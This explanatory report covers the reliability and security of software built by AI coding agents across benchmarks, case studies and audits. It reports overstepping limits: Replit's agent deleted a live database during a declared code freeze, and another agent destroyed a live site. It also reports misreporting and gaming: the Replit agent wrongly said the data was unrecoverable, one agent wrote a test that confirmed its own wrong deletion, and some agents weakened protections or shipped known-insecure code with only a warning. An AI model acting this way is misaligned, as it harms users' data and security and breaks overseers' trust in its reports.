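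An agent that doesn't find existing code may write it again. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of an early 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Carlini notes that language models often rewrite functions a program already has. In the blog, the agent might write separate code for displaying dates on posts, comments and notifications. When the owner later asks for a different date format, the agent has to find all three places, and testing one page won't reveal that it missed the others. In SlopCodeBench, duplication grew by 96% over a run.

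Harnesses have several ways to work within a limited context. One is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Carlini started each session with an empty context, and the agents spent a lot of time orienting themselves in the project. He told them to keep notes on its state for later agents, and made the tests print only a few lines so that useless output didn't take up space needed for code. Another method is to give part of a task to a second agent, which has its own context and reports only its result. All of these methods discard information. If a summary leaves out the reason for an odd-looking line of code, a later agent may remove the line.

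### Very large programs built by agents

Despite these limits, agents have built programs far larger than those in SlopCodeBench. One well-documented early case is Carlini's compiler, which turns C programs into instructions for a processor. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Willison quotes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created several important compiler tools and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

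The compiler also became hard to extend. Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding a stricter automatic check on each change, and he had one agent merge duplicate code and another criticize the design. He then tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, and he concluded that the program had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do. This supports the worry that code becomes harder to extend as it grows, though Carlini set out to find that limit, and several newer models have since overtaken the one he used.

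Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran a larger experiment in January 2026. Its agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, according to Willison. Michael Truell, the company's chief executive, said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Agents have since done better on large programs when they had a complete description of the result from the start. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original as often as it likes, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch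 AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led the first results with 56%, though every model failed the most complex tasks.

The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI considers memorization unlikely to explain the results, since agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. A more important difference from vibe coding is that the target program never changes, so the agent can choose a structure knowing every feature it must support. In SlopCodeBench and in the blog, the agent learns of the next feature only after committing to a design.

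The largest of these projects also had a fixed target. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig, and in May 2026 its developers replaced them with a version in Rust that agents had written. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), gives the main figures. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days and added over a million lines, at an estimated cost of $165,000. For each piece of code, one agent wrote it, two looked for errors and another made corrections. The first complete draft didn't compile, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite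 with AI?*

Before adopting the new version, Bun's developers ran the old test suite on six platforms without removing or skipping any tests, and every test passed. They later found 19 regressions, which they say they have fixed. The port shows that agents can handle a program of this size when they have an existing design to follow and thorough tests, but it is weaker evidence of how easily agents can extend the result.

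Later events don't show clearly whether the code is hard to change. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by Piirainen, a long-standing user, lists release dates that the project announced and missed between July and mid-August, and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision. Agents now write most of these proposals, so the backlog may reflect how fast they produce changes more than how hard the code is to change. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI烧光16.5万美金，11天狂飙100万行代码！传统编程正走向终结* (2026), says the new version had come out by early September.

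The best evidence that a vibe-coded program can keep growing is *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026). Over seven weeks from early October, Rašić had Claude write a browser from scratch, with Opus 5.5 doing the hardest work. He told it which websites should work and refused to take part in technical decisions. The browser now has about 400,000 lines of code, plus 500,000 lines of tests. He uses it for ordinary reading, though it still handles complicated web applications badly. He has never looked at the code and doesn't know what language it is written in. He reports no maintenance problems so far.

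The project nearly failed in its first days. Several agents worked on different features at once, kept editing the same files and spent much of their time resolving the conflicts. Such conflicts would be expected in a coupled program, since a well-divided program mostly keeps different features in different parts of the code. Rašić stopped the conflicts by allowing only one agent to work on one feature at a time, but this leaves any coupling in place.

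His report is one person's impression after less than two months, and he gives no figures on whether later features took more work than earlier ones. Unlike most vibe coders, he also had a finished product for his agent to copy. When the agent was unsure how something should behave, it could write a test page, open it in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and copy the result. On the BBC's site, it got all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. The blog's owner has no finished blog for the agent to copy, so when the owner adds followers and restricted posts, the agent has to either guess who may read the comments or ask.

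## How new changes break earlier features

Besides becoming harder to extend, the blog can lose features it already has, often in parts that the owner's latest request didn't mention.

### How a change spreads

A change can break an earlier feature that uses the same data. Suppose the owner asks for a way for authors to save posts as drafts before publishing them. The agent stores drafts in the same database table as published posts, marks them in a new column and makes the home page skip them. The search page reads the same table but doesn't check the new column, so any visitor can now find unfinished posts.

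A change can also break an earlier feature when both rely on the same function. The blog has one function that fetches all of a user's posts. The profile page uses it to list the posts, and the code for closing an account uses it to find which posts to delete. When the owner asks for profiles to show only the ten latest posts, the agent adds a limit of ten inside the function. From then on, closing an account deletes only the user's ten latest posts and leaves the rest online.

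A change can also violate an assumption that nobody wrote down. The comment code stores each author's username and lets whoever has that name delete the comment, which is safe as long as usernames never change. If the agent later adds a way to change usernames at the owner's request, anyone who takes an abandoned name can delete its former holder's comments, even though the agent never touched the comment code.

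An agent could find the first two problems by searching for every use of the table or the function. The third is harder to find because the assumption isn't written anywhere in the code.

### What a fresh conversation leaves out

An agent that starts a new conversation with only the code can see what the program does, but not which behaviour people rely on and which is accidental. Human programmers have the same difficulty when they inherit a program, but an agent can have it even with code it wrote an hour earlier. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) cites Lehman and Belady's classic argument that continually modified software tends to accumulate complexity and quality risk.

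*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 had to change a set of decorators, wrappers that add behaviour to a function. It searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations" and found that the decorators were new in the latest commit. It concluded that they had no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned them. The agent had added the decorators itself at the previous request, but it no longer had access to that conversation, and the redesign broke two tests for that request.

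An agent's own tests may not catch such a mistake. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, a Kimi model deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. The new test passed, but a previously passing test file now failed.

### How small risks compound

Suppose each change has a 95% chance of leaving every earlier feature intact, independently of the other changes. The chance that twenty changes in a row all do so is

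0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A 90% chance of making twenty changes without a regression requires each change to be safe with probability 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.995, or about one regression per 190 changes.

Cuadron and Gupta measured how reliably agents handle successive changes with BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never learns the results. On average, the ten models tested finished 51% of the chains with every test passing, but only 39% without a fault at any point.

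In a chain with no faults so far, the next request had a 3% to 6% chance of introducing one, depending on the model. Compounding each model's rate over twenty requests predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would complete 56.8% of chains without a fault and Opus 4.8 would complete 28.7%. The actual figures on their first attempts were 55.7% and 27.5%.

This close match would appear whether or not faults are independent. The rate counts only chains that are still free of faults, so multiplying the success rates of successive requests has to give roughly the observed share. It is more informative that, for every model, the risk was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five.

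Not all of these faults are regressions. Among the chains with a fault, 31% to 45% first failed by breaking a test that had passed, 49% to 62% by not delivering what the request asked for, and the rest by doing both at once. Agents broke a passing test at some point in 23% to 43% of all attempts, usually a test for a feature they had built themselves earlier in the chain. A second model re-ran doubtful cases and attributed about one in six of all failures to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

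### Regressions over months of real history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep developing a project over a long period. Each of the 100 tasks, drawn from 68 Python repositories, pairs an early version of a project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents have up to 20 rounds to develop the early version until it passes the later version's tests. In each round, an architect agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent then edits the code to meet them.

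After each round i, the benchmark calculates how much of the gap the agents have closed:

a_i = (n_i − n_0) / (n_target − n_0)

Here n_i is the number of tests that pass after the round, n_0 the number that passed at the start, and n_target the number that pass in the later version. If fewer tests pass than at the start, the formula divides by n_0 instead, so a score of −1 means that every test that originally passed now fails. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average:

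EvoScore = Σ γ^i a_i / Σ γ^i

A value of γ above 1 gives more weight to later rounds. For example, an agent that scores 0.6 in each of three rounds ties at 0.6 with one that scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the second agent's score rises to 0.73. This is meant to reward early work that makes later work easier.

Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the gains were markedly larger for models released in 2026. The study dates from March 2026, so current models would probably do better. In BOBA-Bench, which includes models released as late as September, 57% to 77% of attempts had no regression, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

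SWE-CI's instructions also forbid both agents to run tests, which is unusual. Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Running tests may have helped less than one would expect, since 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' on tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface style, such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for cyclomatic complexity. The models also changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models make the smallest edit that meets the requirement, while developers put effort into structure. This fits the way patches accumulate in the blog. But the index doesn't measure how often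 later changes fail, and a similar measure in SlopCodeBench predicted later success poorly.

### New features continue while regressions accumulate

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called EvoClaw, compares agents' performance on isolated tasks and continuous work. It divides parts of the development histories of seven open-source projects, in five programming languages, into 98 milestones, each a group of changes with a common purpose. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code. When they worked through the milestones in sequence on their own code, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

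The score for each milestone is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

Recall = fixed / required

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

"Required" is the number of tests for new behaviour, "fixed" is the number of those the agent makes pass, and "broken" is the number of existing tests it causes to fail. As the work went on, cumulative recall grew almost linearly, but precision levelled off for every model. The agents could still build new features but increasingly broke old ones.

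Precision is a severe measure, however, and can be low even when most of the program still works. A milestone has on average about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 of the existing ones, or 0.3%, gets a precision of only 18/35, or 51%. A single mistake in a widely shared function could break that many tests.

The drop from 80% to 38% may have occurred because the agents' earlier code was badly organized and hard to build on, even where it worked, or because it contained faults that carried over into later milestones. Cleaner code would help with poor organization, while carried-over faults would require better ways to catch them before the next change.

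### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain (October 2026), has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python repositories. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The agent, instructions and hidden tests are the same both times, so the average difference measures the effect of the inherited code.

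One experiment tested five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when they also had to pass every test from earlier tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the gap was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

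Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed the tests for earlier tasks. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of runs in which the code passed both the new tests and all earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's code | Difference | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
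| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

About two thirds of the inherited repositories already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never fixed those failures. This accounts for part of the 21.9-point gap, because an inherited failure counts against the later task too. But the agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed the earlier tests. The last row excludes cases where an earlier change had already solved the next task, because including them would make the agent's code look better than it is. The 95% confidence interval in that row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any real disadvantage on the combined measure is probably very small.

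One case shows how an earlier fault can make a later task fail. Claude Code, running the DeepSeek model, had to add a function to a Python library that reads diffs, so that the library could read a diff from a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the library could treat it like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which lost the line endings and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the line-splitting method and failed again.

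### Faults left in place or code that is hard to build on

In this experiment, the measurable harm came from faults that agents left in place, not from working code that was hard to build on. Both parts of this conclusion need some qualification.

Many of the inherited faults were failures to complete an earlier task rather than regressions. In 28% of the repositories that failed earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the feature was missing. Even the best combination of system and model solved only 53% of first tasks. The blog's owner would notice a missing feature and ask again, so the experiment probably overstates the loss from missing features in vibe coding. Faults in code that runs but behaves wrongly are more relevant, and where all the inherited failures were of this kind, agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task.

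The evidence that working agent code does no harm comes mostly from easier cases. Agents are more likely to pass the earlier tests when the tasks are easy, and the higher success rates from developers' code in the last two rows suggest that these tasks were easier. The changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, so they could introduce little bad structure.

BOBA-Bench supports the same conclusion with stronger models and longer chains. When all earlier requests had passed their tests, agents scored only about one point lower on their own code than on the developers' code, on average across eleven models. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta also measured how often the next request failed when the previous one had left an undetected fault, compared with the same request on the developers' code. The third column covers cases where the agent repaired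 the fault after an outside message told it only that verification had failed.

| Model | Fault left in place | Developers' code | Fault repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

The first two columns compare the same requests, though the difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. The third column is less reliable because the faults that agents repaired may have been in easier parts of the program. Without any message, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

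*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a larger disadvantage for agent code. The researchers removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave agents a second task that built on either the agent's version or the original. Agents did worse when building on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. The gap may have shrunk since, because the models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are much older than those in BOBA-Bench. Each model also ran only once per task.

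Patel and colleagues found that differences in how the human's and the agent's first versions checked inputs or handled errors predicted which one the second task would succeed on, while differences in complexity or length did not. For example, the agent's function might return an empty value where the human's reported an error. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that the second task would succeed only on the human code, rather than only on the agent's, were 1.83 times as high. But a judge model could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a difference, so most remain unexplained.

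In a similar case from SWE-Maintain, a scheduling library had to work with Python 3. The developers defined replacements for some outdated names once for a whole file, while the agent corrected only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code in the project used the old names, and when the agent worked on the third task from its own version, eight of ten tests failed in code unrelated to the request.

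In these cases, faulty code is hard to distinguish from code that is hard to build on. The agent's version passed every test at the time but lacked something that later code assumed. A more thorough test suite would have exposed this as a fault from the start. Passing all earlier tests is therefore a much stronger guarantee in a project with good tests than in a blog with few or none.

### Programs that agents write from nothing

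SWE-Maintain's programs are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and its chains have only three tasks. Both models started from code that people had written. If the agent's first two changes were about as long as the developers', they made up roughly 2% of a typical program by the third task, so people had still designed nearly all of its structure. In the blog, the agent chose the structure and wrote every line. Poor organization that does no harm in a few short patches could matter more when it extends through the whole program, as in SlopCodeBench.

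BOBA-Bench comes closer to this situation. Over a typical chain, the developers' own changes nearly doubled the program's size, so an agent doing the same work would write almost half of the final version. But the chains still begin with a human design, and the agents can usually run the developers' tests. None of these experiments compares clean programs with tangled ones.

The agents in SWE-Maintain and the main BOBA-Bench runs also get no complaints, whereas the blog's owner reports whatever looks wrong. The blog's remaining faults are the ones the owner doesn't see, such as the search page that shows unfinished drafts. If the owner asks for a weekly email listing new posts, the agent may reuse the search page's code and send those drafts to every subscriber.

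## Faults found in deployed vibe-coded software

The blog's owner tests the application while logged in and using it as intended. Once the blog is public, a stranger can log out, edit a web address or send the server a request that no button on the page produces. Studies of deployed programs therefore deal largely with security flaws, which the benchmarks described so far mostly leave out.

### Security flaws in 200 public applications

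Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, had to identify vibe-coded applications themselves because nobody labels them. They searched GitHub for the settings folder that Claude Code creates and for a line in the header of web pages made with Lovable, a service that builds applications from prompts. They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, very small projects and very large ones. An application counted as vibe-coded if an AI tool, identified by its signature in the commits, had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these projects, 9,041 qualified.

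This test shows who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it, so programmers may have reviewed every line of some of the applications. The speed of development suggests that this was rare, since the median application had 8,254 lines and only 8.4 days passed between its first and last commits.

About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were online. Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the 984 at random and audited them in four steps:

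1. Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each examined every application twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. They reported 11,150 possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates with the help of AI and removed flaws that a person had introduced, leaving 2,125.
3. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
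4. Two of the researchers independently checked the code and the live site, and kept the 1,186 flaws that both judged exploitable.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws as critical and 47% as high in severity. The most common kind was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It appeared in 64% of applications. Injection flaws, which cause a program to treat a visitor's text as code, appeared in 54%. In the blog, a script in a comment might run in the browser of everyone who reads the comment. Faulty checks of a user's identity affected 51.5% of applications.

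The audit probably didn't miss many flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed.

Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications, so the 91% figure can't show whether vibe coding makes software less secure. They cite figures from OWASP, a web security nonprofit, in which broken access control affects only 3.7% of applications. But OWASP's data cover different software and rely on different detection methods, and Deng and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Four AI audits followed by live attacks would probably find flaws in many human-written hobby projects too. A fair test would need a control group of similar young projects, like the one Hora and colleagues used when they counted tests.

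### Causes of the flaws

Two of the researchers also studied the code, comments and history behind each flaw to work out how it arose. The last column gives the share of flaws they rated critical or high. For nonexistent functions, that share comes from subtracting the figures for the other causes from the total.

| Cause | Flaws | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|
| The request didn't mention a necessary security rule, and the agent didn't apply it | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
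| The agent chose an insecure design that was good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
| The agent added a protection in some places but not others | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| The agent weakened a protection to get rid of an error | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| The application depended on a security step that the user didn't take | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
| Nobody finished code that the agent had marked as temporary | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
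| The agent relied on a nonexistent function or a false technical assumption | 13 (1.1%) | 62% |
| The instructions asked for something insecure | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

These labels involve some guesswork because the researchers could see the code but usually not the conversation that led to it. They note that they could see insecure instructions only when someone had saved them with the project, so the figure in the last row is probably too low.

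The largest cause is a missing security requirement. The blog owner's requests, for example, don't say that the server must check each user's identity.

The third and fourth causes come closest to regressions. In one application, the agent made a new group of functions require a secret key but left 11 older functions open to anyone. In another, it responded to an error from the login service by adding a second way to log in, with the username and password written into the code. These two causes account for only 210 flaws, or 18%. Most of the others were probably present from the first version of a feature, so preventing regressions would not have removed them.

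### Repeating the original requests

Deng and colleagues then tested which conditions might have prevented the flaws. For each of 70 flaws, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature and checked whether the flaw came back. They ran each of eight setups three times per flaw, 1,680 runs in total.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, reintroduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs when given a short, non-expert prompt. The rate fell to 11.0% when the prompt added that the code should be ready for production, and to 11.9% when the agent was given a set of security instructions. It rose to 45.7% with a more detailed prompt containing technical instructions, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and applied less security judgement of its own. The weaker model Luna reintroduced flaws in 39.5% of runs, but the stronger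 model Sol was no better than Terra, at 26.2%.

Outcomes differed among the three identical runs in 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly mentioned the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

The experiment checked only for the original flaw, so an agent that avoided it could have introduced a different one. The low rates for the two best setups therefore don't mean that 89% of their programs were secure.

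### Missing access rules in Lovable applications

One widespread flaw in access control can escape an owner's notice. An application made with Lovable runs mostly in the visitor's browser, which queries an online database from Supabase directly, using a key that anyone can read. This is safe only if the database has correct rules, known as row-level security, about which rows each user may read or change.

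*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes applications where these rules were missing or wrong. On 20 March 2025, Palmer examined the requests a browser sent to Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Changing one request gave access to the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. By the next day, Palmer and a colleague had run a script on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. It found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%), which exposed personal details and secret keys for other services. The true share was probably higher, because the script didn't log in or look beyond the home page.

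They notified Lovable on 21 March. On 24 April, the company released a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. A month later, Palmer could still add a record to Linkable and mark it as paid without paying. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May.

*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), notes that Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the application's data. Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but an engineer at another company independently found the same problem in April.

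The fault was in the generated applications, including their database settings, and it reached the public because of a lack of review. If the blog had the same fault, its page might show a delete button only to a comment's author while its database let anyone delete the comment.

### Nine failure patterns from Columbia University

Security is one of nine categories in DAPLab's *9 Critical Failure Patterns of Coding Agents* (2026), from a research group at Columbia University. The researchers built more than 15 applications themselves, one feature at a time, using Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. They recorded hundreds of failures up to November 2025 and sorted them into these patterns:

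- **Presentation:** the page doesn't look as the user asked, for example with a calendar's days in one long column.
- **State:** the application loses track of temporary information, such as the order of items in a list.
- **Business logic:** the code gets the application's own rules wrong, such as prices or permissions.
- **Data management:** the agent designs the database badly or confuses its fields.
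- **External services:** the agent calls another company's service incorrectly or makes up a key for it.
- **Security:** the application exposes private data or doesn't separate ordinary users from administrators.
- **Repeated code:** the agent writes similar functions several times.
- **Codebase awareness:** as the number of files grows, the agent edits the wrong part or misses places that also need the change.
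- **Error handling:** the code hides failures from the user.

In an overview of the work, DAPLab calls error handling and business logic the most serious and common problems, and says that they are often silent. For example, a shop's business logic is faulty if it should take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent writes code that takes 10% off each item over $40. A customer who buys a $50 item and a $30 item then gets $5 off instead of $8. The page shows a plausible total, and an owner who tests the shop with a single $50 item sees the right price.

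Error handling can hide a fault that the program has detected. In a journal application, a button was meant to summarize the day's entry using AI, but the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real key for the AI service. When the request failed, the application displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day", which gives the user no reason to suspect an error unless the entry described a bad day.

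DAPLab overstates the contrast between these silent faults and traditional bugs, which it describes as visible. Human programmers also write code that miscalculates discounts and hides errors. The researchers give no counts for each pattern and built no comparison applications by hand, so their list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Their explanation for the presentation faults, that agents cannot see the page, is also out of date, since Rašić's agent could compare its pages with Chromium's almost to the pixel.

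### Agents' changes compared with human changes

Comparisons with human work exist for pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from five coding agents with 2,275 from people. Both sets came from the same popular Python projects and the same periods, up to November 2025.

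To find changes that introduced bugs, the researchers looked for later commits with words such as "fix" or "crash" in their descriptions. A program then traced the lines altered in each fix back to the commit that had last changed them. If that commit belonged to one of the pull requests, the researchers counted the pull request as having introduced a bug.

The researchers divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than human ones in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and very small even there. The tracing method is also unreliable, since only 39% of the commits it flagged in an earlier evaluation had introduced a bug. Errors on this scale tend to make two groups look more alike than they are.

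In any case, the result provides little evidence about unreviewed code, because maintainers had already rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests, compared with about 15% of those from people. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that agents' rejected pull requests tend to be larger, touch more files and often fail the project's automatic checks. The comparison also didn't match pull requests by type of task, and agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies and tests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a less favourable result from Popescu and colleagues, who studied about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code was less likely to survive and more likely to be changed later.

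With review and selection of this kind, then, agents' changes do not appear to introduce more bugs than human ones. The blog has neither.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed whole projects over time. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, identified 806 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. The comparison relies on a prediction of what each project would have looked like without Cursor:

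Ŷ_it(0) = μ_i + λ_t + Γ′Z_it

Effect = average of (Y_it − Ŷ_it(0)) over the months after adoption

Here Y_it is the logarithm of a measure, such as complexity, for project i in month t. μ_i stands for whatever is constant about the project, λ_t for whatever affected all projects that month, and Γ′Z_it for the influence of measured features such as age, lines of code and number of contributors. The estimated effect on complexity was 0.348, an increase of e^0.348 − 1, or about 42%.

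Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and the increase lasted. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance. Projects added several times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain in speed disappeared after two months.

Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues modelled how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only about 9%. They therefore criticize simple claims that AI lowers code quality, citing a report by GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. They also found that projects with more warnings and complexity added less code the following month, which is consistent with technical debt. But the effect was too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared, and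 they suspect that many developers stopped using Cursor.

This is stronger evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, though projects that adopt a new tool may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Some projects in the control group probably used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. The study also covers older tools, and programmers who may well have read the code. Warnings and complexity can indicate trouble, but they don't measure how many faults users met.

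### Agents with access to live systems

Some of the best-known failures had little to do with the quality of the generated code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and according to SFist (2025) had also told it to show him all proposed changes first.

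Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin the data could not be restored when he asked, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating its development and live databases. Replit also added a planning-only mode for the agent.

The main cause was the agent's permissions. It could delete the database without a person's approval, and the freeze was only an instruction in its context. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is also generated text and doesn't reveal why it issued the command. A similar accident happened in 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data.

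Establishing that generated code caused a major outage is harder. In early March 2026, some Amazon customers couldn't check out or see prices. More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about this and other incidents. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that the note listed AI-assisted changes among the characteristics of a "trend of incidents". Fortune later reported that someone had removed a reference to such changes before the meeting.

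Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the agent's role in that account. The public evidence doesn't show that generated code caused any of the outages.

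### Surveys of outages

Industry surveys give much more dramatic figures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders surveyed at large US and UK companies said their organization had suffered an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey, conducted in July and August 2026, came from Undo, which sells debugging software and so benefits from concern about bugs.

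The figure also doesn't separate correlation from cause. Large companies had outages before they used AI. Now that most professional developers use coding agents every week, most outages that begin with a code change will have some link to these tools, even if the tools don't make outages more likely. Measuring their effect would require comparing the rate of incidents per change with and without AI, or before and after adoption, and Undo's figure is based on neither comparison. A more relevant finding for vibe coding is the leaders' estimate that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their engineers fully understand it.

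## Software built from independent concepts and explicit synchronization rules

One proposed remedy divides a program so that an agent adding a feature has to read and change very little existing code. In Meng and Jackson's 2025 design, each feature of a blog, such as passwords, comments or favourites, has its own module, and no module calls another. Short, separate rules connect the modules. For example, when a reader comments on a post, a rule outside the comment code notifies the post's author.

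### Features scattered across layers and entities

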